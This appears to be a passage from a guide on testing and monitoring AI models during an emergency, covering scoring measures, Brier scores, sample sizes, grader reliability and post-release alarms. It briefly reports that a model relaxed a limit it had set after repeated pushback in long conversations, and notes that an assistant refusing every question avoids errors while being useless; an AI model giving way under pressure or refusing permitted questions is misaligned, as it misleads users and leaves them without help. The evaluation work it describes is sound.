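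Only a test with several turns can reveal these faults. When Anthropic's reviewers read long conversations about harmful requests, they found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. An assistant that does the same might stop recommending a correct isolation rule after the user's third complaint.

### Scoring the answers

| Measure | How to score it | A reply about Orlin fever that fails |
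|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Check each claim against the file and count dangerous omissions | "It spreads through the air" |
| Calibration | Compare stated probabilities with what happened | "Cases will certainly fall next week" |
| Fair statement of each side | Ask supporters of each side whether they recognise their view | "Opponents only care about money" |
| Clarity about dates | Check that the reply dates each rule and study | "The current rule is five days" |
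| Usefulness | See whether volunteers who read the reply know what to do next | "Follow developments closely" |

Omissions should count against accuracy because most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study of medical advice were things the AI systems left out. Usefulness must also be scored because an assistant that refuses every question makes no factual errors. Developers should publish the five scores separately. In a combined score, an assistant could make up for telling people that contaminated food is safe by dating its information carefully.

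The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose the assistant makes three forecasts about Tesmar:

| Forecast | Stated probability | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital's hospitals will fill up this month | 80% | They did | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
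| A second city will report cases this week | 30% | It didn't | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| The ministry will lift its order by Friday | 90% | It didn't | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

The average is 0.94 / 3, or about 0.31. This is worse than the 0.25 the assistant would have scored by saying 50% every time, even though two of its three forecasts were good. If it had put the last forecast at 60%, its average would have been 0.16.

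The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the assistant says *p*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The assistant can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

Three forecasts are far too few to judge any forecaster. With several hundred, the tester can also check calibration directly by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities. The tester still needs the Brier score, because if a fifth of all towns have outbreaks, an assistant that gives every town a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help any of them.

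### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its assistant volunteers an opinion more often when a Republican governor issues an order than when a Democratic one does. The true rates are 10% and 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference (the test's power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the number of prompts needed on each side is

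*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. With 100 prompts on each side, the developer would miss the difference almost three times out of four. Smaller differences take many more prompts to detect, and telling 10% from 8% takes about 3,200 on each side.

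The formula assumes 430 separate prompts. Asking 43 questions ten times each is easier but gives less information, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. If the correlation between those answers is 0.5, the 430 answers give about as much information as 430 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 78, independent ones.

Anthropic's 1,350 pairs are plenty for an overall comparison of this kind. But they cover 150 topics, and nine pairs per topic are too few to show that a model is fair about any one subject, such as school closures.

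### Who should grade

People often disagree about whether an answer is fair. In an Anthropic test similar to its mirrored-prompt test, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time. When models graded the mirrored pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of them and with another Claude model on 94%.

Agreement among AI graders may overstate their reliability, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Two models that both learned from early news reports that the laboratory theory was "debunked" could both fail an answer that correctly called it open.

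AI graders can also differ systematically. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares them on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only called the issue complex and didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude graded such pairs as failures. In an emergency test, a grader as lenient as GPT-5 would reward evasive answers.

Human graders' own politics can influence their ratings. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. A judgment shared by both parties deserves more weight than a complaint from one. But it still measures perceived slant, and an accurate death count can look partisan when one party disputes it.

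The developer should give each measure to the graders best suited to it. Software can check dates. Two specialists who don't know which model wrote the reply can check the facts against the file. To measure fairness, the developer should recruit equal numbers of people from each side, publish each side's ratings separately and count a reply as fair only if most people on both sides accept it. These panels should not vote on facts, because they could approve a popular falsehood.

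AI graders can then score the large number of replies. At least two should come from companies that did not build the assistant, and people should recheck a random sample of their grades. The developer should also include replies with known faults to see how many the graders catch. If a grader catches 90% of volunteered opinions and wrongly flags 5% of clean replies, true rates of 10% and 5% will be measured as 13.5% and 9.25%. The developer will then need about 870 prompts per side, instead of 430, to tell them apart.

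### Watching a real emergency

Testers can't write prompts about rumours that haven't started, so the developer also has to watch what happens after release. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, based on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. By Election Day the share was above 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Anthropic knew the election date in advance, but a pandemic could cause a similar tenfold rise within days and without warning.

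In the October analysis, people asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations. Even if the whole sample was American, that is roughly 25 conversations, far too few to check whether Claude treats both sides alike. During an emergency, a developer should therefore sample conversations about it much more heavily than others.

Testing should also cover issues that don't make national headlines. During the midterms, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races. In an emergency, they may rely on an assistant in the same way for county rules that few journalists cover.

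The developer can do some monitoring without access to users' conversations, by putting a few hundred fixed questions to the live product every hour and comparing the replies with the rules in force. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a useful model for keeping track of such rules. Democracy Works compiles voting rules and deadlines with state and local officials, monitors them for changes and supplies them to ChatGPT. A similar feed of closure orders and isolation rules would help both the assistant and its testers. The feed should contain only rules, because officials' claims about the disease need checking first.

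The developer should set its alarm levels before the emergency, when nobody has a stake in them. Suppose 1% of sampled replies normally state an outdated rule, and graders check 1,000 replies a day. They will find about 10 outdated replies a day on average, and will find 20 or more by chance only about once a year. If an order changes and the true rate rises to 3%, they will find about 30, and an alarm set at 20 will almost certainly go off that day.

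| Warning sign | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Replies state a rule that has expired | Correct them within the hour and notify people who received the old rule |
| A new study or an official reversal contradicts a common answer | Review the evidence the same day |
| Verdicts change when only the party or the user's views change | Check the system prompt, memory and search results, then rerun the paired tests |
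| Outcomes often fall outside the assistant's stated ranges | Widen the ranges and look for what changed, such as a new variant |
| Many replies send people to buy or use something scarce | Say who needs it most and suggest an alternative |
| Questions about an untested rumour multiply | Write and run new test prompts that day |

A minister's complaint, an angry campaign or a fall in the number of users should also prompt a check, but none of them is a reason to change an answer that the evidence still supports.

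Outsiders also need to be able to monitor assistants, because a company under pressure from a government may not publish the warnings from its own monitoring. The Princeton team showed one way to see what real users saw without OpenAI's help. Its volunteers read every answer before sharing it and could hide anything personal. The team collected the answers in four days and published its first results six days later. That was too late for the election, but it would leave plenty of time to correct the answers in an emergency that lasts for months.
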